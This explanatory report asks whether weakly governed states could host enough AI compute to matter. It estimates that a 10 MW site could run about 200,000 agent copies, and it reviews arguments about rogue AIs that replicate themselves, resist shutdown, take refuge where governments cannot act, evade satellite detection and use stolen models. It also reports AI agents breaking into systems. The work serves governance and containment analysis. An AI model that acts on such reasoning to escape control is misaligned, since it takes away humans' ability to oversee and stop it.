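# Whether weakly governed states could physically host strategically significant compute

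## Weak states, data centers and the units used to measure them

AI systems run on specialized chips, and nearly all of those chips sit in data centers, which supply them with electricity, remove their heat and connect them to the internet. Every data center is on some country's territory, and a government with working police and courts can order the operator to shut it down or cut the power itself. Many plans for containing a dangerous AI implicitly rely on governments being able to do this.

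A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any lawful operator and against human interests. The worry is that such a system, or people who serve it for money or out of conviction, might place computers in a country where no government can or will switch them off. Software crosses borders easily, but it needs powered chips to run.

"Compute" here means the processing capacity of specialized AI chips. It is strategically significant when there is enough of it to change the outcome of a conflict with a hostile AI. A rogue AI might use a large site for training, the computation that produces or improves a model, to create a more capable successor. It might instead use the site for inference, the computation that runs a finished model, to run many agent copies, each an instance of the model that works on tasks by itself.

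### What counts as a weakly governed state

A weakly governed state is one whose government cannot reliably enforce its rules across its territory or on its own officials. For example, nobody may carry out a ministry's shutdown order, or an inspector may take a bribe to discard a file. The extreme case is territory outside government control, which can exist even in a country with a functioning government. Moldova's government, for instance, cannot enforce its orders in Transnistria, the breakaway strip along the country's eastern border.

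A government may have all the police it needs to shut down a data center and still protect it, because the site pays well or because hosting it annoys a rival. Such a state is unwilling to act, not weakly governed in the sense above, though the machines keep running in either case. The distinction matters because pressure or payment may change the mind of an unwilling government but does little when a government is unable to act.

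Two published measures roughly indicate which countries are weakly governed. The Fragile States Index, from the US research organization Fund for Peace, adds up twelve indicators worth up to ten points each, so the worst possible score is 120. In the 2024 edition, Somalia scored 111.3, Sudan 109.3 and Norway 12.7. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators rate countries on six dimensions, including government effectiveness, rule of law and control of corruption, which bear more directly on whether an order to close a data center would take effect.

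Both measures are national averages, and neither directly measures whether a government controls a particular site. North Korea is in the more fragile half of the Fragile States Index, yet its government controls its territory tightly. Moldova's score is a poor guide to conditions in Transnistria. Foreign ownership of a site also complicates control, even in a well-run country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps which parts of the AI supply chain belong to a country's firms and which take place in its territory. Vietnam's firms hold one position on the map, while its territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of connection alone gives a government control over the activity.

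### From the power line to the chip

Electricity usually reaches a large data center through a high-voltage line that ends at the site's own substation, where transformers step the voltage down. Some operators instead generate power on site, typically from natural gas, because a grid connection would take too long (Ostrovsky 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*). A backup system sits between the substation and the computers. If the supply fails, batteries take over within a fraction of a second, and generators, most often diesel, start up to carry the load for longer.

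The power then goes to the racks, which are fridge-sized cabinets that hold the servers. An AI server contains several AI chips along with ordinary processors, memory and power converters. Very fast links join the chips within a server or rack, and a second network joins the racks, so that thousands of chips can work together on one model. The connection to the outside world is separate and carries far less data than the internal network.

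Nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat, and densely packed chips produce a lot of it in a small space. Ostrovsky writes that in a modern site, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates that absorb heat from the servers. The coolant passes that heat to water, which releases it outdoors. The outdoor equipment is large enough to see in satellite images.

Engineers measure the power this support uses with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the overhead at the large sites it follows at 20% to 50%, or a PUE between 1.2 and 1.5. The 96 sites together have 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of computer power, or "IT power", and 19.6 GW in total, for an average PUE of about 1.3.

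Those figures are consistent with Ostrovsky's statement that less than half of a data center's power reaches the AI chips. PUE counts all the power used inside the racks as useful, including power for memory, ordinary processors, fans and network switches.

A figure in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts, may therefore refer to the chips alone, all the IT equipment or the whole site, and sources do not always make clear which. The whole-site figure is at least twice the figure for the chips alone. Sites also use less power than their capacity. Epoch AI finds that large AI sites typically draw 60% to 80% of capacity on average, because some machines are always idle or under repair.

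### Counting compute in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ too much in performance to be compared by count alone, so analysts convert them into a common unit. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the amount of AI compute provided by one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

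The H100e measures theoretical performance. Actual performance also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, especially when they run AI agents. According to a November 2026 finding listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. So for someone who wants to run many copies of an agent, an H100e of compute is worth more in a new chip than in an old one.

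A convenient but slightly generous rule is that each megawatt of total site power supports 1,000 H100e of compute. OpenAI, which has the best-documented large fleet, disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that this corresponded to 1,743,000 H100e, or about 917 per megawatt, with a 90% confidence interval of 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 (660 to 1,150 per megawatt).

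The check is less independent than it looks, because Epoch AI calculated the compute from the power, using chip specifications and assumptions about which chips OpenAI had. A second estimate, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), offers some outside support. It divides OpenAI's reported $16 billion of cloud spending in 2025 by plausible rental prices and gets broadly the same result.

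Colossus 2, the SpaceXAI site in Memphis, Tennessee, has a similar ratio of compute to power. It has 1,112,000 H100e on 946 MW of IT power, or 1,175 per megawatt. At an average PUE of 1.3, that falls to about 900 per megawatt of total power. Older hardware provides less compute per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW to run at once, which works out at roughly 670 H100e per megawatt. A site built from actual H100s, at 700 watts each and with total power at twice chip power, would get about 700. Weakly governed states are more likely to have second-hand or older chips than the newest ones, so the rule may overstate a site's compute there by about 40%.

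| Total site power | Compute at 1,000 H100e per MW | Average US homes with the same demand | Share of all AI compute sold by end of 2025 | A comparable amount of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 1,000 H100e | 800 | 0.005% | About six racks of Nvidia's GB200 generation |
| 10 MW | 10,000 H100e | 8,000 | 0.05% | CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, in May 2025 (7,800 H100e) |
| 100 MW | 100,000 H100e | 80,000 | 0.5% | Colossus 1 in September 2024, then the world's largest |
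| 1 GW | 1,000,000 H100e | 800,000 | 5% | Colossus 2 in 2026, the world's largest |

The smallest of these would fit in a large room, while the biggest is a campus that uses as much electricity as a city. The 100 MW site has changed most in standing. It would have led the world two years ago, but *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study of data center economics, calls that size "large, but no longer frontier-training scale".

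### How much AI compute exists, and where

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Installation takes months, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 17.1 million for world capacity, which is close to that range given how rough all such figures are.

The compute in newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock of compute grew 2.6-fold in 2026, matching the latest annual figure, it would reach around 50 million H100e by the end of the year. A 100 MW site's share would then fall from 0.5% to 0.2%. The site could still do everything it did before, but its opponents would have far more compute to counter it.

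The largest single sites have grown even faster, with the record for compute at one site doubling every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 now holds the record. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is second with 1,019,000 H100e, and the Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is third with 818,000. New Carlisle draws more power than either of the others, but its Amazon-designed chips deliver less compute per watt, measured in H100e.

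Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. According to an October 2026 analysis of customs records, reported on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, the US has taken in 72% of the compute added worldwide since 2022, and China about 10%, even counting its home-made chips. All other countries together took in about 18%. 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the analysis, that the method works because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. According to the same report, the American share rose to 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026, and China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute because its chips are weaker.

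The Chinese figure is the least certain. An earlier Epoch AI count of known clusters in May 2025 put China at 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such cluster data for China as a lower bound because the country discloses little, and customs records don't show where smugglers send chips after import. No plausible correction would change which of the two countries ranks higher.

Both are compute hubs, countries that already hold a large share of the world's AI compute. Most of Europe is not. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the European Union's share of high-performance AI compute below 5% in 2025, and they found no major publicly known AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Rich, well-governed countries with good grids can evidently have very little AI compute, so weak government is not the only reason a country might lack it, and lacking it does not prove that a country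 could not host any.

Some of the remaining compute has gone to places that had almost none a few years ago. DayOne's Nusajaya site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, grew from 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026 and now ranks fifth in the world by IT power. On the Indonesian island of Batam, a site owned by the US company Oracle reached 84,000 H100e in the spring of 2026. In the United Arab Emirates, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's Stargate project to open with 250,000 H100e at the end of 2026 and reach 2 million by 2028. For comparison, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has roughly 78,000 H100e, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

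None of these host countries scores close to Somalia or Sudan on the Fragile States Index. But Malaysia's rise shows that a country can go from a minor host to a leading one in little more than a year when foreign companies supply the chips and the money. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a few companies have mostly decided which countries get large sites.

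Nobody has a complete map of the world's AI compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI's database of individual sites covered 86 data centers, which held an estimated 44% of the total. Much of the other 56% is presumably in ordinary commercial data centers that researchers have not yet catalogued, rather than in hidden ones. Still, the uncatalogued share is at least several million H100e, hundreds of times the capacity of a 10 MW site.

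## Three answers and where they part

Hardly anyone has asked directly whether a weakly governed state could host strategically significant compute. But people have argued at length about related questions: where AI companies will build, whether anyone could get rid of an AI that copies itself, and how to keep chips away from terrorists. Those arguments point to three answers. The first is no. The second is yes, because a small site would be enough. The third is yes, but only if outsiders built and ran the site.

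### No, because the sites are too big to build or hide

The case for no combines a forecast of where companies will build with proposals to govern AI through its electricity supply. The people who made these arguments had other purposes, so anyone who answers no has to join the pieces together, roughly like this:

1. To matter in a conflict with governments and leading AI companies, a rogue AI would need compute on the scale of their largest sites, which means hundreds of megawatts or more.
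2. Only a few rich and orderly countries can provide the power, equipment and builders for such a site.
3. Outsiders would notice the site long before it was finished.
4. Once they noticed it, they could stop it.

Much of the evidence on power and secrecy comes from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, whose main example is OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. The site covers 875 acres and will need about as much electricity as Seattle. About 3,000 people from several organizations were working there in July 2025, and vetting them all would be hard. Epoch AI concludes that a project of this size is much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was, because so many people are involved and the cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, analysts can estimate a site's capacity fairly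 precisely by combining satellite images with permits and hardware specifications.

Epoch AI expects AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 GW of power by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of the power the United States generates, but it would be 25% of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. These percentages make power look like a bigger obstacle than it is, because they compare the demand of a whole national AI industry with each country's grid. A rogue AI might need only one site, and Epoch AI accepts that smaller countries could still build a few gigawatt-scale sites.

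The forecast also doesn't show that a host must be orderly. Companies choose Texas partly because it has less red tape, and a state that enforces few rules has even less. The most plausible reason a host would need order is to attract investors. The Abilene site will cost about $32 billion, and few investors would spend that much where no court could protect their property.

Some writers on AI safety see energy as a way to control AI. They argue that models are easy to copy and chips are small enough to smuggle, but a very large site needs land, transformers and usually a grid connection, and authorities can attach conditions to all of these. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public power company, already has a separate rate category for blockchain computing above 50 kilowatts. If it finds that a blockchain customer requested the power for another purpose, it can charge different connection costs.

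That method needs a utility that can check what its customers are doing. In a weakly governed state, the transformers would be just as easy to spot, but the local utility might never inspect the site, or might take money to ignore it, so pressure would have to come from abroad. Supporters of the method also concede that it works worst when dangerous AI is cheap, scattered or off the grid.

### Yes, because a small site would be enough

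Much of the case for yes comes from an online exchange in 2024 between AI safety researchers. They were discussing autonomous replication, the ability of an AI to obtain money and computers, copy itself and keep going without human help. Their question was whether anyone could stop such an AI, and the host country came up only in passing. Applied to weak states, the argument runs:

1. The rogue AI starts with a finished model, because someone stole, leaked or published it. It therefore needs compute mainly for inference.
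2. A small site can run enough agent copies to do serious harm.
3. As AI methods improve, the compute needed for any given ability falls.
4. Nobody can keep track of every small batch of chips.
5. The host state therefore has to provide very little. Its officials only have to miss the site or leave it alone.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, opened the exchange by arguing that an AI able to earn more than its chips cost to rent could keep multiplying. If it could also adapt and resist shutdown, it would need to survive in only one place to spread again. Segerie estimated a 60% chance that such an AI would set off a gradual, irreversible loss of control.

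Richard Ngo thought this threat overrated, at least for AIs near human level. They would live on the margins of society while people tried to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading labs while using far less compute. Buying more compute would not solve the problem, because an operation that spends millions of dollars on it attracts the police. Ngo compared rogue AIs to North Korea's weapons program, a real problem but a small one next to a race between the United States and China.

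Hjalmar Wijk defended a narrower claim than Segerie's. Wijk argued that even a concerted effort might fail to shut down every rogue AI of roughly human ability, because chips were already spread around the world and many sellers asked buyers few questions. Strict controls in the United States and allied countries would not be enough if some other countries kept looser rules, perhaps to attract AI talent. This is the closest the exchange came to discussing host states, but Wijk's example is a government that chooses lax rules, not one too weak to enforce strict ones.

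Wijk added that the claim did not imply that rogue AIs could get 5% or more of the world's AI chips, or as many as a well-funded company. Wijk expected the world to shut them out of most of the supply, and their position to worsen as producers handled newer chips more carefully.

Wijk's 5% limit still allows for a lot of compute. Five percent of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025 was about 1 million H100e, as much as a 1 GW site holds. A rogue AI with a tenth of that would be well within the limit and still have the compute of a 100 MW site.

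Running a model takes far less. Wijk roughly estimated that a very large one, with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), could run on 160 H100 chips in 20 servers, though the links between the servers might slow it down. That is about a sixth of what a 1 MW site could hold. The estimate supports the idea that a small site could keep a rogue AI running, but it doesn't show that the site would be strategically significant.

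Ryan Greenblatt gave one reason a modest rogue AI might still matter. If governments and companies agreed to slow down AI development because it had become too dangerous, rogue AIs would not join the agreement and might overtake the labs that did. Ngo replied that a world able to organize a slowdown could also clamp down on rogue AIs. Greenblatt agreed that this would reduce the risk, but thought that cutting rogue AIs off completely might be considerably harder than slowing down. He guessed that powerful AIs at large could make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work. Weak states are a reason to side with Greenblatt, because a clampdown has to reach places where nobody has much control, while a slowdown needs the consent of a few governments and companies that can control their own sites.

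Another participant suggested that a rogue AI might steal more compute than the labs own. Perhaps it could, but most of the machines worth stealing are in the United States and China, whose governments can have them switched off. A weak state would become useful to the AI only later, as a refuge.

The skills under discussion were mostly hypothetical in 2024 but are less so now. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) covers self-spreading programs that use AI agents to adapt to the machines they reach. Such agents can run on openly available models. Compute is therefore a larger part of what still limits a rogue AI.

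Falling compute requirements are harder to interpret because better methods help everyone. A small site can do more each year, but so can the labs and the defenders, who have far more chips. The trend favors the small site if the danger comes from reaching a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a pathogen. It may not help the site at all in hacking, where success depends on its strength relative to the defenders.

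### Only as a guest of outsiders

A country can host a large data center without supplying the chips or the money, as Malaysia does. Malaysia is not a weakly governed state, but the arrangement might work in one:

1. A weakly governed state may have land, energy and lenient rules to offer. It does not have enough chips, capital or experienced engineers.
2. A foreign company or government can bring all of these, and a power plant as well.
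3. Whoever brings them keeps most of the control, because the site depends on them for spare parts, staff and money.
4. A rogue AI would therefore have to win over or deceive the outsider. A weak host would not be enough.

This answer is also pieced together from work written for other purposes. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that countries in the global south could influence whether dangerous AI emerges, partly because foreign cloud companies have data centers there. They open with a warning from Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that AI governance is "only as good as the worst governed country, company, or technology." Poorer countries tend to have cheaper land, and their governments are keener to attract investment, so they may offer tax breaks and other incentives.

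Their evidence comes from stronger states, chiefly India and Singapore. They treat 10 MW as the minimum for a site that could train the most capable models. Only 325 to 1,400 of the world's tens of thousands of data centers met that threshold in 2023, but it is now far too low for frontier training. Some of the examples are also weak. Abungu and colleagues cite a 10 MW solar farm that serves Amazon's data center in South Africa, but the size of a solar farm is little indication of the size of the data center.

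Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) raises concerns about the same arrangement from the owner's side, looking at agreements to build large AI sites in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A host government may have the legal power to make a company hand over data or change how it operates, and it gains further leverage if American companies come to depend on its sites. This weakens the premise that outsiders keep control. They can stop sending chips, but they can't easily take back the ones already installed.

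A host may also be unable to protect the site. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. Brookings notes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can be enough to take a large cluster offline. This fragility is a risk for an American company building abroad, but it would help governments trying to stop a rogue AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make the fullest argument for controlling the supply of chips. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Such threats work less well on "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states), whose behavior is harder to predict. The alternative is to limit what these actors can do. Chips are a good place to start because few companies can make them and inspectors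 can count them.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licenses that name the recipient, owners would report resales and moves, and inspectors would compare the chips on site with the records. Chips could also check which country they were in. Under this system, a weak state could get large numbers of chips only through a supplier that other governments knew about. In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rogue regimes might acquire large stocks of chips, so they evidently don't think existing controls rule that out.

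Hendrycks and colleagues support their focus on compute with a 96.5% correlation between the compute used for AI models and the models' capabilities. That correlation concerns what it takes to create a capable model, so it is weak evidence about what it takes to run a stolen one. They cover theft separately, with measures to protect the models themselves. If those measures fail, controls on large chip purchases would do much less to contain a rogue AI.

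A state can also be a pariah without being weakly governed. North Korea, a pariah that firmly controls its territory, could protect a site far better than Somalia could, and its officials would be much harder to bribe or bypass.

### Six disagreements that decide the matter

The amount of compute needed matters most, because it affects how much everything else matters. Ngo had in mind AIs that must keep up with the leading labs, while Wijk was asking whether AIs could survive at all. Both could be right. It is still unclear how much more compute AIs would need to affect the outcome than to survive, and whether a slowdown at the labs would reduce that difference.

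Power looks like a prohibitive obstacle if a site must draw on a weak national grid, but much less of one if the site can generate its own or use energy that nobody else is buying. People who think power is prohibitive can point to examples such as a stalled data center project in Kenya, while those who disagree can point to the Bitcoin mines that run on Ethiopian hydropower.

The dispute over chips is partly about quantity. Wijk thought it nearly impossible to stop rogue AIs from getting any chips, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep large stocks out of the wrong hands. Controls that let some chips through could still achieve that. The hard cases are stocks of intermediate size, perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, where the answer depends on how useful older chips would be.

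The need for workers is easy to overlook in this debate. Abilene needed thousands of builders, while a 1 MW site might need only a small crew. Greenblatt pointed out that rogue AIs would have vast amounts of skilled labor. That labor could design a cooling system or diagnose a fault, but people would still have to install the pump. It is unclear how far AI advice can make up for a shortage of experienced technicians.

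Distance adds little to a model's response time. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and about four times as long to reach Tokyo, while a model needs around 10 seconds to write 1,000 words. A remote site could therefore serve agents anywhere. The disagreement is over whether its connection would be reliable, whether outsiders could cut it, and whether it could carry the much heavier traffic of training across several sites.

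On visibility, Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellites can easily find undeclared data centers. The evidence for this comes mostly from very large sites, and detection has limits. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a warning from Epoch AI that many sites under 100 MW could together hold significant compute. Even a visible site will keep running unless somebody is able and willing to stop it. Foreign governments have known about North Korea's nuclear weapons program for decades and have not managed to end it.

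## How much compute would matter: running many agents and training a frontier model

Wijk's concern was survival, which requires only inference, while Ngo's was keeping up with the leading labs, which also requires training. Inference and training have very different site requirements.

Inference splits into independent jobs. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes, so one modern rack can hold the whole model and run many agent copies from it. Those copies don't need to communicate with copies in other racks. If an operator adds racks or loses half of them, the number of agents changes roughly in proportion. Ten 1 MW sites can run about as many agents as one 10 MW site.

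Training a frontier model is a single job shared by many chips. Each chip processes part of the data, then they all combine their adjustments to the parameters before the next step, and this cycle repeats for months. One slow chip can hold up the rest, so the network inside the site matters a lot. Companies can divide a run among several campuses, as Google DeepMind has done, but the total computation stays the same, so a developer with half the chips has to train for twice as long or accept a weaker model.

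### How a rack of chips writes text

Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how many tokens per second the world's newest Nvidia chips could write. Its example is Kimi K2.6 running on the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. Kimi K2.6 was the most capable openly available model in May 2026 and about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025. A rogue AI could run on such a model without anyone having to steal it.

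The first stage of each request is prefill, in which the model reads the prompt. The chips can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. For each token, they do one multiplication and one addition with every parameter in use (32 billion of Kimi K2.6's 1 trillion), plus further operations that relate the token to earlier ones. A rack needs about 1 millisecond for a prompt of 8,000 tokens. It keeps the intermediate results in memory as a "KV cache" so it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt for every new word. Prefill involves a lot of arithmetic but moves little data, so the chips' arithmetic speed limits it.

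The model then writes its answer, a step called decoding, one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For every token, the rack must move all 500 gigabytes of parameters from memory to the processors again. At 576 terabytes per second, that takes 0.87 milliseconds per token, or 868 milliseconds for a 1,000-token answer. The arithmetic for each token takes far less time, so if only one agent were using the rack, the processors would be idle most of the time. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can move data between memory and processors, therefore limits decoding speed.

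Many agents can share each pass through the parameters, however. Each additional agent adds only about 0.5 milliseconds of data movement, to read its own KV cache, and 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The chips can do arithmetic for some agents while fetching data for others. So if B agents each submit an 8,000-token prompt and receive a 1,000-token answer, the whole round takes as long as the slower of two processes:

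- arithmetic, which takes 1.5 × B milliseconds
- data movement, which takes 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The two are equal at about 870 agents. Up to that point, adding agents raises the rack's total output. Beyond it, arithmetic caps total output at about 667,000 tokens per second, so adding agents only makes each one write more slowly.

Longer contexts cut output sharply. An agent's context is everything it has to take into account, such as its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier steps. A context of 128,000 tokens takes sixteen times as much reading as one of 8,000. The chips must also relate each token to the earlier ones, which takes work that grows with the square of the context's length. The KV cache grows too, and the chips have to read all of it for every token they write. Epoch AI estimates that the 48,000 racks of Nvidia's two newest kinds that customers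 had bought by the end of 2025 could together write 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token contexts, 6 billion with 25,000-token contexts and 500 million with 128,000-token contexts.

These totals allow for hardware falling short of its specifications. Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 test runs of a nearly identical model, Kimi K2.5. The calculation fit the tests best when it assumed 65% of the chips' stated arithmetic speed, 30% of their stated bandwidth and an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections reduce a GB200 rack's estimated output on short contexts from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. The corrected figure is still an extrapolation, because even the largest tests used much less than a full rack.

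### Agents at a 10 MW site

Converting output per rack into agents per site requires knowing how much power a rack uses, which can be worked out from a benchmark. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), by the AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a system can serve at once at an acceptable speed. Nvidia reports 57.5 agents per chip for the GB300, the GB200's successor, and 61,400 agents per megawatt of chip power. Each chip therefore drew about 0.94 kilowatts, and the 72 chips in a rack about 67 kilowatts.

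Chips account for about 40% of the power an AI data center uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. At that share, each rack requires about 170 kilowatts of the site's power, or 130 without cooling and other overhead. A 10-megawatt site can therefore power about 60 racks, or 4,320 chips.

Epoch AI assumes that users want at least 35 tokens per second, about the speed of several commercial services. Dividing the site's total output in tokens per second by 35 gives the number of agents it could run at once.

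| Context per request | Tokens per second, one rack | Tokens per second, 60 racks | Agent copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 400,000 | 24 million | 690,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 125,000 | 7.5 million | 210,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 10,400 | 620,000 | 18,000 |

Context length alone changes the answer almost fortyfold, and agents' contexts are usually long. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) recorded 393 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for their benchmark. In tests based on these sessions, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens, so the bottom row seems the most relevant.

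But the bottom row assumes that the rack processes the whole context from scratch for each request. An agent's next request mostly repeats the previous one with a little added, so the operator can keep the KV cache and process only the new part. Quilici and colleagues found that the chips could reuse more than 90% of their earlier work when they had enough memory. The main limit is then how many agents' caches fit in memory. In one of their tests, a server with eight B300 chips (a close relative of the GB300) handled 384 sessions at once, or 48 per chip.

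Artificial Analysis allows this kind of reuse in its benchmark, where requests average about 27,000 input tokens. At 57.5 agents per chip, the 10 MW site would run about 250,000 agents at 30 tokens per second. The model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is larger than Kimi K2.6, which should lower the count, but agents spend part of each session waiting for their tools, which frees capacity for others. Two quite different methods give 210,000 and 250,000, so about 200,000 is a reasonable central figure for a well-run site with new chips.

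A rogue AI based on a stolen frontier model could run fewer copies at the site than one based on a free model such as Kimi K2.6, though each copy would be more capable. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, costs 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit, while Kimi K2.6 sells for about what it costs to run. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much to run, and the site could support about 55,000 copies of it. Quilici and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's largest models have around 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.6.

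### Older chips and faster agents

Chip age matters even more than model size. In the same benchmark, Nvidia's H200, a chip from the H100's generation, served 1.4 agents per chip and 2,600 per megawatt of chip power. A 10 MW site would run only about 10,000 agents on H200s, compared with 250,000 on GB300s. Measured in H100e, the two sites would look similar, at roughly 7,400 for the H200 site and 10,800 for the GB300 site.

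The gap is so wide because the newer chips have more memory, can do arithmetic with shorter numbers, and are connected by very fast links that let all 72 chips in a rack work together on a large model. Artificial Analysis warns that the older chips' results may have more room for improvement, because its own staff set up the H200 test while Nvidia tuned the GB300 systems.

The gap also depends on the model. Nvidia says that on agent workloads, the GB300 produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the H200 when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and about 80 times as much when running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A site with old chips would do better with a smaller model. Old chips would therefore seriously handicap a rogue AI that is itself a very large model, since it could not switch to a smaller one without losing some of its ability.

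An operator can also run fewer, faster agents. When fewer agents share each pass through the parameters, each one gets its tokens sooner, but the site's total output falls. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off and finds the maximum generation speed at each cost per token.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) considers 1,000 hypothetical 2027 chips, together equal to 100,000 H100e, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. The chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second. Each fast copy would work thirty times as quickly, but total output would be about 93% lower. That loss might be acceptable when hours matter, such as in an attack on a network whose owners are trying to repair it. For work that divides easily, such as searching a lot of software for flaws, the slower copies would get more done.

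### Why counting "workers" is misleading

A group of 200,000 agents would not necessarily do the work of 200,000 people. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a company like OpenAI could deploy 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

The first step was to estimate how many tokens GPT-5 produced per day. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for inference, enough to produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT's traffic, about 4 billion messages a day, suggested 20 trillion. Combining the two gave a median estimate of 19 trillion.

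The harder step was deciding how many tokens equal a day of human work. One method used the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute. That is 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. The other method counted the tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens per task, or 0.8 to 8 million per eight-hour day, which would make the output equal to that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. The 7 million figure is a compromise between the two methods.

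In proportion to its compute, a 10 MW site would have about 150,000 such workers. This fits fairly well with the count of agents, since an agent that writes 35 tokens per second around the clock produces 3 million tokens a day, or 0.4 to 4 working days by the software measure. But the two calculations agree mostly because they have similar inputs, and neither tests whether a token of AI output is worth as much as a person's thought.

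An older method compares chips with the brain. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, OpenAI's inference compute equaled that of about 100,000 people, about one-seventieth of Epoch AI's estimate. The brain figure is very uncertain, so this doesn't refute Epoch AI's estimate, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of unit.

A more basic objection is that AI systems can't do everything a worker does, however many copies there are. A November 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the organization's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Copies of one model also tend to share its weaknesses, so if one copy can't solve a problem, the other 199,999 may well fail in the same way, whereas 200,000 people would try very different things.

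Counting workers can also understate the danger, because some harms require a particular skill and very little labor. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, an openly available model, studied security patches that had not yet reached users and wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Even a 1 MW site could easily handle work like this, so running more copies at a larger site would add little to the threat of any single attack. A larger site would, however, allow more attacks at once and let agents manage stolen money, deal with people and defend the operation at the same time.

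### The power needed to train a frontier model

The power demand of the largest training runs passed 100 MW in 2025, according to a study by Epoch AI and the US electricity research institute EPRI. It had been growing 2.2-fold a year. Computation per run grew 4- to 5-fold a year, but power demand grew more slowly because chips became about 40% more energy-efficient each year and companies spread the work over longer periods.

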